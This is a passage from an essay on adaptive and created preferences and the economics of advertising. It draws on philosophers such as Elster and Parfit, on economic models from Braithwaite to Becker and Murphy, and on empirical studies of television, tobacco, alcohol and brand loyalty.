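A person can also become more satisfied by wanting less. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In the 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster saw this adjustment as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

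Elster worried about what this means for theories that judge a society by how far people get what they want. Taking the grapes away doesn't make the fox any less satisfied, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. He has lost a want that he couldn't satisfy, whereas the bakery's customers have gained one that the bakery can satisfy.

In Hemmerich's version of the problem, a prisoner named Beth longs to be free. She could try a secret tunnel, which would probably work, or take a pill that is certain to end her desire for freedom. If only frustrated wants matter, she should take the pill, which Hemmerich considers absurd. Hemmerich adds that none of the other rules has this implication, but proportionalism does if Beth has no other frustrated wants, because the pill then guarantees her a perfect score, while the tunnel might fail.

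Each rule in the table rewards a supplier for adding wants or for removing them, and differentialism and proportionalism reward both. So a critic of created wants can't simply pick the rule that condemns the drug. Antifrustrationism gives the supplier no credit for the drug, but it favors Beth's pill.

It doesn't follow that adapting is always bad. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately limit their wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that even many preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. A footballer who fails to turn professional might take up coaching children and, after a few years, not want to trade it for a professional career. It would be odd to tell the coach that this contentment doesn't count. If gaining a want and losing one can each be good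 or bad, we need a way to tell which changes are good.

### Telling education from manipulation

Any test should get some fairly clear cases right. A music teacher takes on a reluctant eight-year-old whose parents insist on piano lessons, and by sixteen the pupil wants to play every day. A cigarette maker hands out free samples, and a student who accepts one is smoking a pack a day ten years later. A restaurant owner hires an adviser who praises every idea, and after two years the owner can't bear criticism and values the adviser more than ever. Most people would say that the teacher educated the pupil and that the cigarette maker and the adviser did something worse.

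One test is whether people endorse the want when they think about it. This relies on what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. People can also wish for a want they lack. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because it seems a pity to miss out on so many dishes.

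Endorsement works well for the pupil, who is glad to love music, and for the many smokers who wish they didn't want to smoke. But it fails for the restaurant owner, who sincerely thinks it is good to value a supportive adviser, because the adviser's praise has shaped both the owner's desire for praise and the owner's opinion of it. Ashton and Franklin, who want recommender systems to respect people's wishes about their own wants, concede that a system could set out to change those wishes too. Endorsement can also fail in the other direction. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish about one's wants shouldn't automatically override a strong want, and the case of the person with the severe upbringing illustrates the problem.

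Asking for consent beforehand avoids this problem, because the supplier hasn't yet changed anyone's mind. Requiring consent would allow someone to help the researcher develop a taste for mushrooms, but it gives almost exactly the wrong answers in the other cases. It would rule out the piano lessons, because the pupil didn't consent and, at eight, couldn't have known what loving music would be like. It would allow the cigarette, which the student agreed to try, perhaps even after reading the warning on the packet. It could also allow the adviser's encouragement, since the restaurant owner may have hired the adviser precisely for that.

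A refusal doesn't prove much either. Heathwood imagines that you are offered a new life in an unappealing city, with a job and friends that don't interest you now, and a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would then have more of what you wanted than you do now. Heathwood would refuse and expects that nearly everyone else would too, but still thinks the new life would be better for the person who led it. People also refuse unfamiliar food that they would love if they tried it, and it is easy to agree that they are missing something.

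Perhaps the answer depends on how the supplier produced the want. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the wants they have. This counts against the adviser, since flattery usually stops working once people recognize it. It is less helpful with cigarettes, because a smoker who understands how nicotine works can crave the next cigarette just as much. We could extend the objection to any method that doesn't work by giving people reasons, but it would then count against the music teacher too. Children come to love the piano partly through repetition, praise and occasional rewards, and few eight-year-olds could explain how they came to love it.

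The last test is whether the person would regret losing the want. The pianist would hate to stop caring about music, while many smokers would be glad to lose the craving. But the restaurant owner would also be sorry to lose the taste for encouragement, and so would a smoker who enjoys every cigarette.

The answer also depends on when we ask. A pianist who lost all interest in music might not miss it, and the same person, given a football coach as a child instead of a piano teacher, might have grown up with no regrets. Parfit discusses a similar problem in choosing between going to a party and staying in to read *King Lear*. If he would be glad of his choice either way, gladness alone can't show which evening was better, since each would then be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That is reasonable for an evening at home but risky when a supplier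 produces the gladness, because the comparison favors whichever supplier is best at making people pleased with what they have become.

These tests fail for related reasons. Endorsement and regret depend on the judgment of someone the supplier may already have changed, and consent depends on that of someone who doesn't yet know what the new want is like. The same methods also often produce both good and bad wants.

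Heathwood's remark about conflicting desires suggests a better test, which is how the new want affects the wants that the supplier left alone. The restaurant owner still wants the restaurant to stay open, which is harder for someone who can't bear criticism. Most smokers want to live a long time, and smoking makes that less likely. The piano pupil misses some afternoons of football, but learning the piano probably doesn't interfere with much else. The test gives the expected answer in all three cases. It doesn't work for the complacency pill, which leaves too few of the old wants to judge by, and it gives no reason to object to a want that is merely pointless.

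### What each side has to assume

Anyone who criticizes a supplier for shaping people's wants needs a standard other than how satisfied those people are afterwards. One possible standard is the wants the supplier hasn't changed, so the criticism is strongest when the supplier has changed only a few wants and has clearly made the others harder to satisfy.

The critic could instead hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit calls this an objective list theory, and the bad things on such a list might include being deceived and being manipulated. The critic can then object to the flattering adviser even if the restaurant does well, but must also tell some contented people that they are worse off than they think, and defend the list to those who disagree with it. The origin of the want isn't enough by itself to justify the objection, because the critic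 would then have to object to the music teacher as well.

A defender has to assume that the wants people end up with are the right ones to judge by, even when a supplier chose them. Heathwood accepts this and its consequences, including that the complacency pill would lead to a better life. Defenders who reject that can make the weaker claim that want-shaping is harmless when people enjoy the result and lose nothing else they care about. That may well be true of the cheap loaf, but defenders have to show it for each product, and a high satisfaction score isn't enough.

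## Three accounts of what advertising does to buyers

When a supplier changes what people want, our judgment of the change can depend on whether we use their old wants or their new ones. But an advertisement can also increase sales without changing anyone's wants, for instance by telling people where to buy a product. So economists need an account of what advertising does to buyers before they can judge it.

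Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) surveys a century of attempts to explain how advertising affects buyers. Economists before 1900 paid little attention to advertising, partly because their main theory assumed that consumers have fixed tastes and already know every product and price. Such consumers have no reason to respond to an advertisement. The persuasive account drops the assumption that tastes are fixed, and the informative account drops the assumption that consumers know everything. The complementary account keeps tastes fixed but counts advertisements among the things consumers have tastes for. Bagwell finds all three plausible and concludes from the evidence that none of them holds in every market.

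### Advertising as persuasion

The persuasive account was the usual one in the first half of the twentieth century. It holds that an advertisement makes people value a brand more, although the product is the same. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that a firm whose market becomes "uncomfortably perfect", meaning too competitive, can use advertising to attach its customers more firmly. The account predicts that prices will rise, because loyal customers put up with increases, and that new firms will struggle. The economist Braithwaite argued in 1928 that a new firm probably must spend more on building a reputation than the established firm did, because it must overcome the established firm's reputation.

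Braithwaite judged the effects of advertising by the tastes people had before they saw it. Suppose a campaign raises the most someone would pay for a second bar of soap from $1 to $3, and the shop charges $2. The person buys it, but by their original tastes they have lost a dollar. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for their purchases and what they do pay. Braithwaite showed that if we measure it by the old tastes, buyers can gain from a monopolist's advertising that increases demand only if the price falls. Even then, they may lose more on the extra purchases than they save on the others.

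Advertising may lower prices because, as Edward Chamberlin pointed out in 1933, a firm that sells more may be able to produce more cheaply. But the firm also has to recover the cost of the advertisements, and customers who have grown attached to a brand care less about its price. Chamberlin concluded that you can't tell from theory alone whether advertising raises prices.

### Advertising as information

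In the 1960s, Chicago School economists argued that buyers lack information they want and that finding it takes time. George Stigler treated advertising as a way for buyers to learn who sells what, and at what price, with less searching. Someone who knows of only one bakery pays whatever it charges, but can go to the cheapest after getting leaflets from several. The informative account therefore predicts that advertising lowers prices, weakens buyers' attachment to particular sellers, and helps new firms, which need to make themselves known.

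Many advertisements contain hardly any information, but Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that they still inform people indirectly, especially about goods that buyers can judge only by using them. The maker of a good shampoo gains more from a first sale than the maker of a bad one, because its customers come back, so it can afford to advertise more. People who buy the most advertised shampoo will therefore tend to get a good one, even if they have never thought about why. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, objects that the bad shampoo may be cheaper to make. Its maker then earns more on each first sale, and in extreme cases the worst brand advertises the most.

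The economist John Quiggin doubts that ordinary advertisements inform people much. His blog post *TANSTAAFL* (2015) notes that consumers pay for magazines that review products, whereas firms have to pay television stations to show their advertisements. One reader replied that information can be useful and still be less entertaining than the program it interrupts. That seems right. The payment shows that viewers would rather watch something else, but they may still learn something from the advertisements.

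If advertisements only inform people, they are fairly easy to judge, because tastes stay the same. Suppose a month's bread costs a bakery $10 to make and sells for $30, and a household that has never heard of the bakery would pay up to $45. A leaflet that reaches this household creates a benefit of $35, of which the bakery gets $20 and the household $15. If the leaflet costs $25, the bakery won't send it, although the total benefit exceeds the cost. A monopolist whose advertising informs people without raising its price will therefore advertise too little. Competing sellers can also advertise too much. Schmalensee describes a model by Gerard Butters in which they send the right number of purely informative advertisements if consumers can't search for themselves, but too many if they can.

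### Advertising without any change in tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists can explain advertising without changes in taste, even when it looks like pure persuasion. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who explains behavior by a difference in tastes has to leave the problem to someone else, while one who assumes that tastes are stable has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes and may learn something. They admit that they can't prove the assumption directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

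In Stigler and Becker's model, people ultimately want things like prestige, health or entertainment, which they produce for themselves from the goods they buy, their time and their knowledge. Suppose a $60 pair of shoes gives its wearer two units of prestige, at $30 a unit. If an advertising campaign leads the wearer to believe that the shoes give three units, prestige now costs $20 a unit, and the wearer buys more shoes without wanting prestige any more than before. They write that it is "neither necessary nor useful" to say that advertising changes tastes, and they name Galbraith as their opponent.

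They insist that this is more than new vocabulary because it has different implications. For example, a jewelry designer competes with the makers of large cars and expensive furs, who also sell prestige. If there are so many competitors that the designer can't affect the price of prestige, a campaign that makes the jewelry seem 50 percent more prestigious lets the designer charge 50 percent more. A designer with fewer competitors would gain less, because supplying more prestige would lower its price. Competition can therefore increase the incentive to advertise. But this assumes that designers can set their work apart equally well however many competitors they have. And because nobody can observe units of prestige, almost any rise in sales could be interpreted as a fall in the price of prestige.

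In the model, advertising can also work through false beliefs, since Stigler and Becker say households may believe "correctly or incorrectly" that they are getting more for their money. Someone who buys a useless wrinkle cream has the same taste for smooth skin as before, but has wasted the money. The objection to this kind of selling still holds if tastes are stable, but it becomes an objection to tampering with the buyer's beliefs instead of their wants.

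### Advertisements as goods and bads

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) gives the best-known version of the complementary account. It treats an advertisement as a good that raises the value of the advertised product, as going to the movies makes people want popcorn. A person's tastes are described by a fixed function, U(A, X, Y), which gives their satisfaction from the amount of advertising they take in (A), the amount of the advertised product they have (X), and everything else they consume (Y). The theory requires only that an extra unit of X adds more satisfaction when A is larger.

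The advertisement itself is a good if people would pay for it and a bad if someone would have to pay them to accept it. Becker and Murphy believe many television advertisements are bads that work by making people anxious, envious or guilty. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, a summary of their theory, compares these advertisements to divorce and unemployment, which make people miserable and lead them to drink more.

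An advertisement can sell a product and leave its buyer worse off, even if tastes never change. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 10 with their old phone and would be 12 with a new one, but paying for the new one would lower it by 4. They keep the old phone, since buying would leave them at 8. Then they see an advertisement that makes old phones look embarrassing. Their satisfaction is now 5 with the old phone and would be 11 with the new one, before subtracting the 4. They buy it and end up at 7, which is better than 5 but worse than the 10 they started with.

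Becker and Murphy say that television programs compensate viewers for watching the advertisements. Quiggin concludes that, by the model's own test, most of what we think of as advertising is an economic bad, because people have to be compensated to watch it. On this reading, the model supports Galbraith in most respects, although Galbraith's obituary in *The New York Times* suggested that Becker and Stigler had disproved his view of advertising. Quiggin compares advertisements to the free salted nuts in a bar, which make people want beer. Billboards are worse, since they take people's attention without giving a program in return, and Quiggin would tax them.

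The test isn't perfect, because advertisements could come bundled with programs even if people didn't dislike them. Bagwell mentions that selling advertisements separately would also be hard because sellers couldn't easily make sure that everyone who watched had paid, or that everyone who took payment had watched. People who pay extra for a streaming service without advertisements are better evidence of dislike, since a bad is something people would pay to get rid of, and Quiggin is probably right about most television advertising.

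Viewers don't necessarily lose overall, since they may think the program is worth the interruption. But they can make a sensible trade only if they know what the advertisements will do to them, just as someone offered free nuts needs to know that they cause thirst.

When people do enjoy an advertisement, or the prestige it gives a product, a monopolist may advertise too little. As with the bakery's leaflet, the seller bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Bagwell finds that this result holds as long as the advertising doesn't raise the product's price. Advertising that adds prestige often does raise the price, and buyers may then gain or lose. The complementary account yields no general prediction about brand loyalty, because loyalty depends on tastes that nobody can observe.

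### Judging persuasion by old tastes and by new ones

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), Dixit and Norman tried to judge advertising that changes tastes without deciding which tastes are right. They allowed either the old tastes or the new ones as the standard, as long as the same tastes were used to judge the situations before and after the campaign. This is a fixed standard, as opposed to a shifting one, which judges each situation by the tastes people have at the time.

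Suppose a monopolist has no production costs and faces the demand curve price = a − quantity. At first a is 10, and the monopolist does best by selling 5 units at a price of 5, for a profit of 25. Advertising that costs 10 would raise a to 12. The monopolist would then sell 6 units at a price of 6, for revenue of 36. It would keep 26 after paying for the advertising, which is more than the original 25, so it advertises.

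The total surplus is what the units are worth to buyers minus the cost of the advertising. The price doesn't affect this total, because it only moves money from buyers to the seller. Judged by the old tastes, the first five units are worth 9.5, 8.5, 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, or 37.5 altogether, and a sixth would be worth 4.5. Judged by the new tastes, each unit is worth 2 more.

| Tastes used to judge | Consumer surplus before and after | Total surplus before and after | Change in total |
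|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | 12.5 → 6 | 37.5 → 32 | −5.5 |
| New tastes throughout | 22.5 → 18 | 47.5 → 44 | −3.5 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | 12.5 → 18 | 37.5 → 44 | +6.5 |

The campaign changes consumption only by adding a sixth unit. It costs 10, and the unit is worth 4.5 by the old tastes and 6.5 by the new ones, so the campaign is wasteful either way. The monopolist profits only because the campaign also raises the price by 1 on the five units people were already buying. Without that extra 5, the monopolist would lose 4.

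Dixit and Norman found that, in general, small amounts of advertising that raise the price are profitable whenever they are socially worthwhile, but can also be profitable when they are not. A profit-maximizing monopolist will therefore do too much of such advertising, even judged by the tastes of the people it has persuaded.

The result depends on the rise in price. Suppose a regulator holds the price at 5. After the campaign people buy 7 units, and the monopolist makes 25, as before. The two extra units are worth 8 by the old tastes and 12 by the new ones, and the advertising still costs 10. Total surplus therefore falls by 2 if we use the old tastes and rises by 2 if we use the new ones. Schmalensee makes the same point more generally. It follows almost immediately that there is too much advertising if the "true" tastes are those people had before any of it, and just as easily that there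 is too little if they are the tastes people would have after unlimited advertising.

The example also treats all the buyers as one person. In a comment on the paper, Shapiro (1980) showed that the result for new tastes can fail when there are several buyers. If, for example, the campaign has the most effect on a household that was buying nothing, then by the new tastes the original five units were going to the wrong people, and the campaign does some good by redirecting them. The example leaves out other products too. Buyers spend 36 after the campaign instead of 25, and Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997) point out in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* that people with a fixed budget who buy more of one thing must buy less of another.

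Advertising can leave buyers worse off by both their old tastes and their new ones. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes two groups who trade a fixed stock of two goods. One group uses up some of its goods on promotion, which makes the other group willing to trade on worse terms. In Steedman's example, the promoters end up with more of both goods, so their customers have less of both and are worse off by any tastes that favor having more. When the answer depends on which tastes we use, Steedman thinks we also have to ask how the new ones came about. If people changed their minds because they learned something true, the new tastes may deserve more weight.

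### Is the advertisement part of what people enjoy?

The table's last row gives a much better result than the other two because it includes an extra 10, since buyers now see 2 more in value in each of the five units they already had. Dixit and Norman deliberately left this out. Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected in a comment that Dixit and Norman had overstated their conclusion by ignoring the possibility that people value the advertising itself. If a campaign makes a watch more prestigious, people who would have bought one anyway get more out of wearing it, and the extra 10 is a real benefit.

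In that case the last row applies the same standard before and after the campaign. The buyers have always preferred a prestigious watch to an ordinary one, and the campaign has made an ordinary watch prestigious. The comparison is therefore fair if the advertising improved the product, but mistaken if it changed what buyers wanted. Sales data can't show which happened, because in both cases the monopolist sells 5 units at a price of 5 before the campaign and 6 units at a price of 6 after it.

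Dixit and Norman agreed in their reply that this was the real issue. Alston and colleagues quote them as asking whether advertising is "itself an object of preferences" or only shifts people's preferences among goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first answer because they disliked the implications of the second. Becker and Murphy later chose the first, which lets economists keep using their ordinary methods.

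But the extra 10 isn't necessarily a benefit, even if we treat advertisements as something people care about. What someone would pay for a product measures the difference between having it and going without. Advertising can increase that difference by making the product nicer to have, as when sneakers make their wearer feel like a basketball star, or by making it worse to go without, as in the phone example. Consumer surplus goes up in both cases, but in the second the buyer would have been better off if the advertisement had never existed. Fisher and McGowan's objection is therefore a good one for advertising that people enjoy, but much weaker for advertising that works by making them dissatisfied.

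### What a score taken afterwards compares

A change in satisfaction scores usually corresponds to the comparison in the table's last row. Suppose the monopolist surveys its customers before and after the campaign, and their answers accurately reflect their consumer surplus. They report 12.5 in the first survey, using their old tastes, and 18 in the second, using their new ones. Their surplus has fallen by either set of tastes, from 12.5 to 6 by the old and from 22.5 to 18 by the new, but the surveys make it look as if the campaign has made them happier with what they get for their money.

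This can happen without anyone lying, and the monopolist may sincerely believe the survey. An optimizer that keeps whatever raises the score will keep the campaign, because the score rises by the same amount whether the advertising improved the product or changed the customers.

Judging by a fixed standard requires information that the two surveys don't collect. To judge by the old tastes, the monopolist would have to find out before the campaign what people would think of paying 6 each for six units. To judge by the new tastes, it could ask customers after the campaign whether they would rather go back to buying five units at 5 each, and in this example they would say yes.

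## What the evidence shows about advertising and wants

Economists have since measured much that Galbraith guessed at. They usually measure purchases, which alone can't show whether wants have changed. These studies bear on Galbraith's third premise, that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, and on his assumption that advertising makes people want more goods in total. They can't test his second premise, that a created want can't be urgent, because that is a value judgment.

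### One more advertisement for a familiar brand

Companies tend to advertise when they expect to sell a lot anyway. An ice cream maker buys more advertising in July, so a researcher who compared months would credit the advertising with sales caused by the weather. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, tried to avoid this mistake using data on 288 brands in 12,671 American stores from 2010 to 2014. They compared each store's weekly sales with its own sales in other weeks, allowing for the season and for national trends. The remaining variation in how much advertising a city sees each week is partly luck, because companies buy most of their television time long in advance and have to fit the rest into whatever slots are left. As a check, the researchers also compared stores on either side of a border between two television markets, where neighbors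 see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same results.

An advertising elasticity is the percentage change in sales that follows a one percent change in advertising. The median brand's elasticity was 0.014, so 10 percent more advertising would raise its sales by about 0.14 percent. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Reviews of earlier studies had put the average elasticity above 0.15, perhaps because researchers are more likely to publish large effects. Randomized experiments in the 1980s had found an average of 0.05 for established products. These experiments showed different commercials to different households through their cable connections.

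Effects this small rarely cover the cost of the advertising. The median brand sold about $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. Ten percent more advertising would cost about $1.05 million and bring in about $480,000 in sales. If the maker keeps 30 percent of that, it gets back about $140,000, or 14 cents for each extra dollar spent. This estimate is rough, because a brand with median sales may not have median advertising spending, but Shapiro and colleagues arrive at a similar figure and find that the advertising in a typical week loses money for more than 80 percent of brands.

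This is a problem for Galbraith, whose main evidence in 1958 was how much companies spend on advertising. If companies will spend millions on advertisements that sell very little, their spending isn't good evidence that they are creating wants. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers believe advertising works better than it does, and that others would rather not find out because the answer might hurt their careers. This doesn't seem to fit Galbraith's description of managers as careful planners in *The New Industrial State*.

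But the study covers mostly established brands, and it measures the effect of advertising a little more or less than usual. Advertising may do more for unfamiliar products. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) describes experiments in which eBay stopped paying for advertisements next to searches for its own name. Most people who would have clicked on them reached eBay through the ordinary search results instead. Advertisements next to other searches did bring in customers who were new or bought rarely. The paper's own evidence is more favorable to advertising, because an app maker that shut off its advertisements everywhere also lost users who had been finding the app without clicking on one.

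*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites Todri's 2022 finding that people who block advertisements search less, spend less online and buy less from new brands. All this fits the informative account of advertising fairly well. Someone who already shops at eBay learns nothing from a reminder that it exists, but someone looking for a secondhand guitar may not have thought of it.

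### When television arrived

A better test of Galbraith's argument would compare people who see a lot of advertising with people who see hardly any. A freeze on television licenses in the United States created a similar comparison by accident. From 1948 to 1952, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, approved no new television stations while it worked out how to allocate frequencies. Cities that already had a station kept it, and many others had to wait.

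In county figures from the Census of Business, retail sales grew by 3 to 4 percent more, on average, where people could receive television. Cars made up a third of the difference, and television advertising seems to have raised sales growth only for durable goods. People buy staples like milk without prompting, but a new car is easier to put off, and the neighbors can see it. These figures are the best evidence for Galbraith's assumption that advertising raises total demand, and the concentration in cars also fits his claim that people copy one another.

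There are several reasons for caution. Retail sales can rise without total spending rising, since a family that buys a car may spend less on train tickets. Some households may have bought a car in 1950 that they would otherwise have bought in 1953. Television programs about comfortable suburban families may have increased car sales more than the commercials did. The places that got television early were also building more highways and having more babies, and a growing suburb needs cars with or without television. Historians might say that television encouraged both trends by spreading a picture of the good life that included them.

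If advertising made people want more than they could afford, they should have borrowed more. *The Role of Television in Household Debt* (Baker and George, 2011) uses survey data from the 1950s to compare households that got television early with those that got it late. Early access made households more likely to carry debt and to borrow for household goods. They owed more on durable goods, but their total non-mortgage debt was no higher. So television may have changed what people borrowed for more than how much they borrowed.

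Baker and George also found suggestive evidence that people worked more to pay for what they had seen. This fits Galbraith's view that persuasion kept people in rich countries working. But Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, used Social Security work histories and found that the launch of a television station reduced the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired. Some younger men may still have worked longer hours to buy a car, but for older people television seems to have mattered more as a reason to stay at home.

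### Western commercials in East Germany

East Germany provides a cleaner comparison. Most East Germans could watch West German television, including the commercials, but about a tenth of the population couldn't because they lived too far from the transmitters or behind mountains. Dresden, the largest city without reception, became known as the "valley of the clueless". East German television carried no advertising until shortly before reunification in 1990, and East German shops didn't sell most of what the Western commercials showed. The companies weren't trying to reach these viewers, so the results can't be due to companies advertising where demand was already high.

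Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, looked at what East Germans bought once they could buy Western goods. Those who had been able to watch Western television spent more on the kinds of goods it had advertised most. For each extra minute of daily advertising a category had received in the 1980s, they spent 1.5 percent more on it than people without reception did. By 1998 the difference had disappeared.

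The effect is modest for about a decade of commercials, but it shows that advertising can shift spending between whole categories of goods, not just between brands. That supports Galbraith's third premise. The effect could also come from information, since viewers knew about products that people in Dresden had not yet discovered, which would explain why Dresden caught up.

Bursztyn and Cantoni found no meaningful effect on total consumption or saving, and they conclude that this runs counter to Galbraith. The finding is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because from 1990 everyone in East Germany could watch Western television and visit Western shops. If commercials make people want more goods in general, people in Dresden may have caught up before the first survey. The comparison can detect only an effect that lasts after people in Dresden started watching too.

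### Whether tobacco and alcohol advertising creates smokers and drinkers

Tobacco companies have long said that their advertising only moves smokers between brands, and for a long time most of the evidence supported this. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 1997) cites a research survey which concluded that advertising had little or no effect on total tobacco consumption, and a study that found much the same for alcohol. Several researchers even found that people smoked more after a ban.

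Motta offers an explanation for this. Advertising directly increases demand, but it can also raise prices, as the persuasive account predicts, and a ban removes both effects. Suppose a ban would cut cigarette sales by 2 percent if prices stayed the same. If companies can no longer compete on image, they may compete on price instead, and a 10 percent fall in price might raise sales by 4 percent. People would then smoke about 2 percent more than before. This is a good reason to combine a ban with a higher tax, but it doesn't show that advertising creates no smokers, because in this example advertising creates some smokers while the higher prices it causes deter others.

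The 1971 American ban on cigarette commercials on television and radio is particularly hard to interpret. From 1967, broadcasters that showed these commercials also had to give time to anti-smoking messages, roughly one for every three commercials, and the ban ended both. Cigarette makers hadn't opposed the ban, and Motta notes that their profits and share prices rose afterwards, as one would expect if each had been advertising mainly to keep up with the others. But they lobbied hard against a ban in Europe, perhaps because they thought demand there could still grow, or that a ban would start a price war.

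Thomas (2019), in *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?*, uses the television freeze to compare people who were different ages when television reached their area. Two people of the same age in similar cities might have got it at 15 and at 22. Thomas estimates that television raised the share of people who smoked by 5 to 15 percentage points, which would mean about 11 million more smokers by 1970. The effect was strongest on people who had television between the ages of 16 and 21. An earlier version, in Thomas (2017), *Essays on the Influence of Media*, reports that the rate at which people took up smoking rose by 10 to 30 percent within two years of television's arrival and had not been rising unusually beforehand.

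These effects are very large, and they depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the areas that got television first, 60 percent of respondents had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, compared with 58 percent in the areas that got it last. Thomas also can't separate the effect of the commercials from that of everything else on television. The variety host Arthur Godfrey chain-smoked the sponsor's cigarettes on the air, which was partly an advertisement, but film stars who smoked may have had the same effect without being paid.

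If Thomas is right about age, that would help explain why the older studies found so little. Suppose 2 percent of the population reaches smoking age each year and 40 percent of them start smoking. If a ban lowered that to 30 percent, the share of smokers in the population would fall by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year, which a study of annual sales could easily miss. After fifty years, when everyone had grown up under the ban, the share would have fallen by 10 points.

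More recent studies of bans mostly find that they work. An Australian analysis of 16 studies with about half a million participants found that where there were bans, the odds of smoking were 20 percent lower and the risk of starting was 37 percent lower (reported in Chadwick, 2025). In a country where 25 percent of people smoke, 20 percent lower odds would reduce that share to about 21 percent. The larger effect on starting fits the idea that advertising influences young people most. The researchers think comprehensive bans would probably have a larger effect (BMJ Group, 2025). But governments that ban advertising often also raise taxes and restrict smoking in public places, so it is hard to tell how much each measure contributes.

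The evidence on alcohol is thinner. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* (2025), from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, treats it as established that marketing causes young people to drink more. It reports that Norway's 1975 ban, which covered all media and nearly all alcoholic drinks, was associated with a 7.1 percent fall in drinking. Lithuania banned alcohol marketing completely in 2018. *Full alcohol marketing ban and adolescent drinking patterns* (2026) compares about 84,000 students aged 15 and 16 in Lithuania and five other countries, and finds that Lithuanian students got drunk 35 percent less often than they would have without the ban. But Lithuania also raised its drinking age from 18 to 20 in 2018, which probably explains some of that reduction, and the study has only one round of data from after the change.

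Tobacco advertising probably creates smokers, mostly by reaching people who haven't yet started, and alcohol advertising probably has a similar effect. Tobacco is Galbraith's strongest case, since companies competing for one another's customers seem to have increased the total number of customers. But cigarettes are addictive, so a small influence at 17 can lead to decades of sales, far more than the same influence would produce for a non-addictive product such as mustard.

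### Brand preferences that last for decades

Brand preferences can be durable, even for a product like mustard. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that a leading brand with half the market in one American city may have only 9 percent in another. These differences can persist for decades. Yet people often can't tell the leading brands apart in blind tests. In the Pepsi Challenge of the 1970s, more than half of the tasters chose Pepsi, although Coca-Cola was the dominant brand.

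Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied people who move to test whether local preferences simply reflect local prices or what the shops stock. They matched the purchases of about 38,000 households in 238 product categories with the states where people had been born and now lived. After a move, people face the same products, prices and commercials as their new neighbors, so any remaining difference in what they buy must come from the past.

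When people move to another state, their brand purchases immediately shift about 60 percent of the way toward the pattern in the new state. Suppose the leading brand of mayonnaise has 70 percent of the market in someone's old state and 50 percent in the new one. The brand's share of a typical migrant's mayonnaise purchases drops from 70 percent to 58 percent right after the move. The remaining 8-point gap shrinks very slowly, taking more than twenty years to halve. Bronnenberg and colleagues could still detect a difference fifty years after the move. They infer that lasting brand preferences account for about 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares.

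These preferences are an unusually clear case of created wants, because people would have had different ones if they had grown up somewhere else. Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, since people are unlikely to need twenty years to learn what the local mayonnaise tastes like. But these are preferences for one brand over another, and they don't show that anyone eats more mayonnaise, which Galbraith needed for his argument about total production. Brand preferences can still cost people money, as when someone pays much more for a branded medicine than for a chemically identical one at the same pharmacy.

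It is less clear how much of this is due to advertising. Past experience matters more in heavily advertised categories and in those where other people can see what one buys. But Bronnenberg and colleagues found considerable persistence even in categories with little advertising and low visibility. They think habit is probably part of the explanation. If so, much of the preference comes from using the product, and advertising or entering the market early matters mainly because it gets people to start using it.

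### How small and large effects fit together

These studies can seem to contradict each other. Shapiro and colleagues find that advertising has little effect on sales, while other studies find that people's surroundings have shaped their purchases for decades or led millions of them to smoke.

Part of the explanation is that the studies measure effects over very different periods. In their main estimates, Shapiro and colleagues assume that advertising loses a tenth of its remaining effect each week, which leaves less than half a percent after a year. They get similar averages when they estimate the rate instead. But their method also sets aside lasting differences between stores. If fifty years of commercials had made Chicago shoppers loyal to a brand of mustard, the method would not attribute that loyalty to advertising. This makes sense for estimating whether next month's advertising will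 pay, but it removes the slow effects that Bronnenberg and colleagues were looking for. They estimate that the influence of a year's experience with a brand fades by only about 2.6 percent a year.

The effect of advertising also depends on how much people have already seen. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the average American child saw Coca-Cola products 198 times in a year on prime-time television. The 199th exposure probably changes very little, and it would be a mistake to multiply that small effect by 199 to estimate the combined effect of all the exposures. In 1948, by contrast, many people, including some 17-year-olds, were seeing their first commercials.

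Besides carrying advertisements, television gave people new things to talk about and new ideas of how others lived, and anyone who bought a car because of it became an example to the neighbors. The large estimates therefore exceed the small ones partly because they include these influences, which no single advertiser paid for or controlled.

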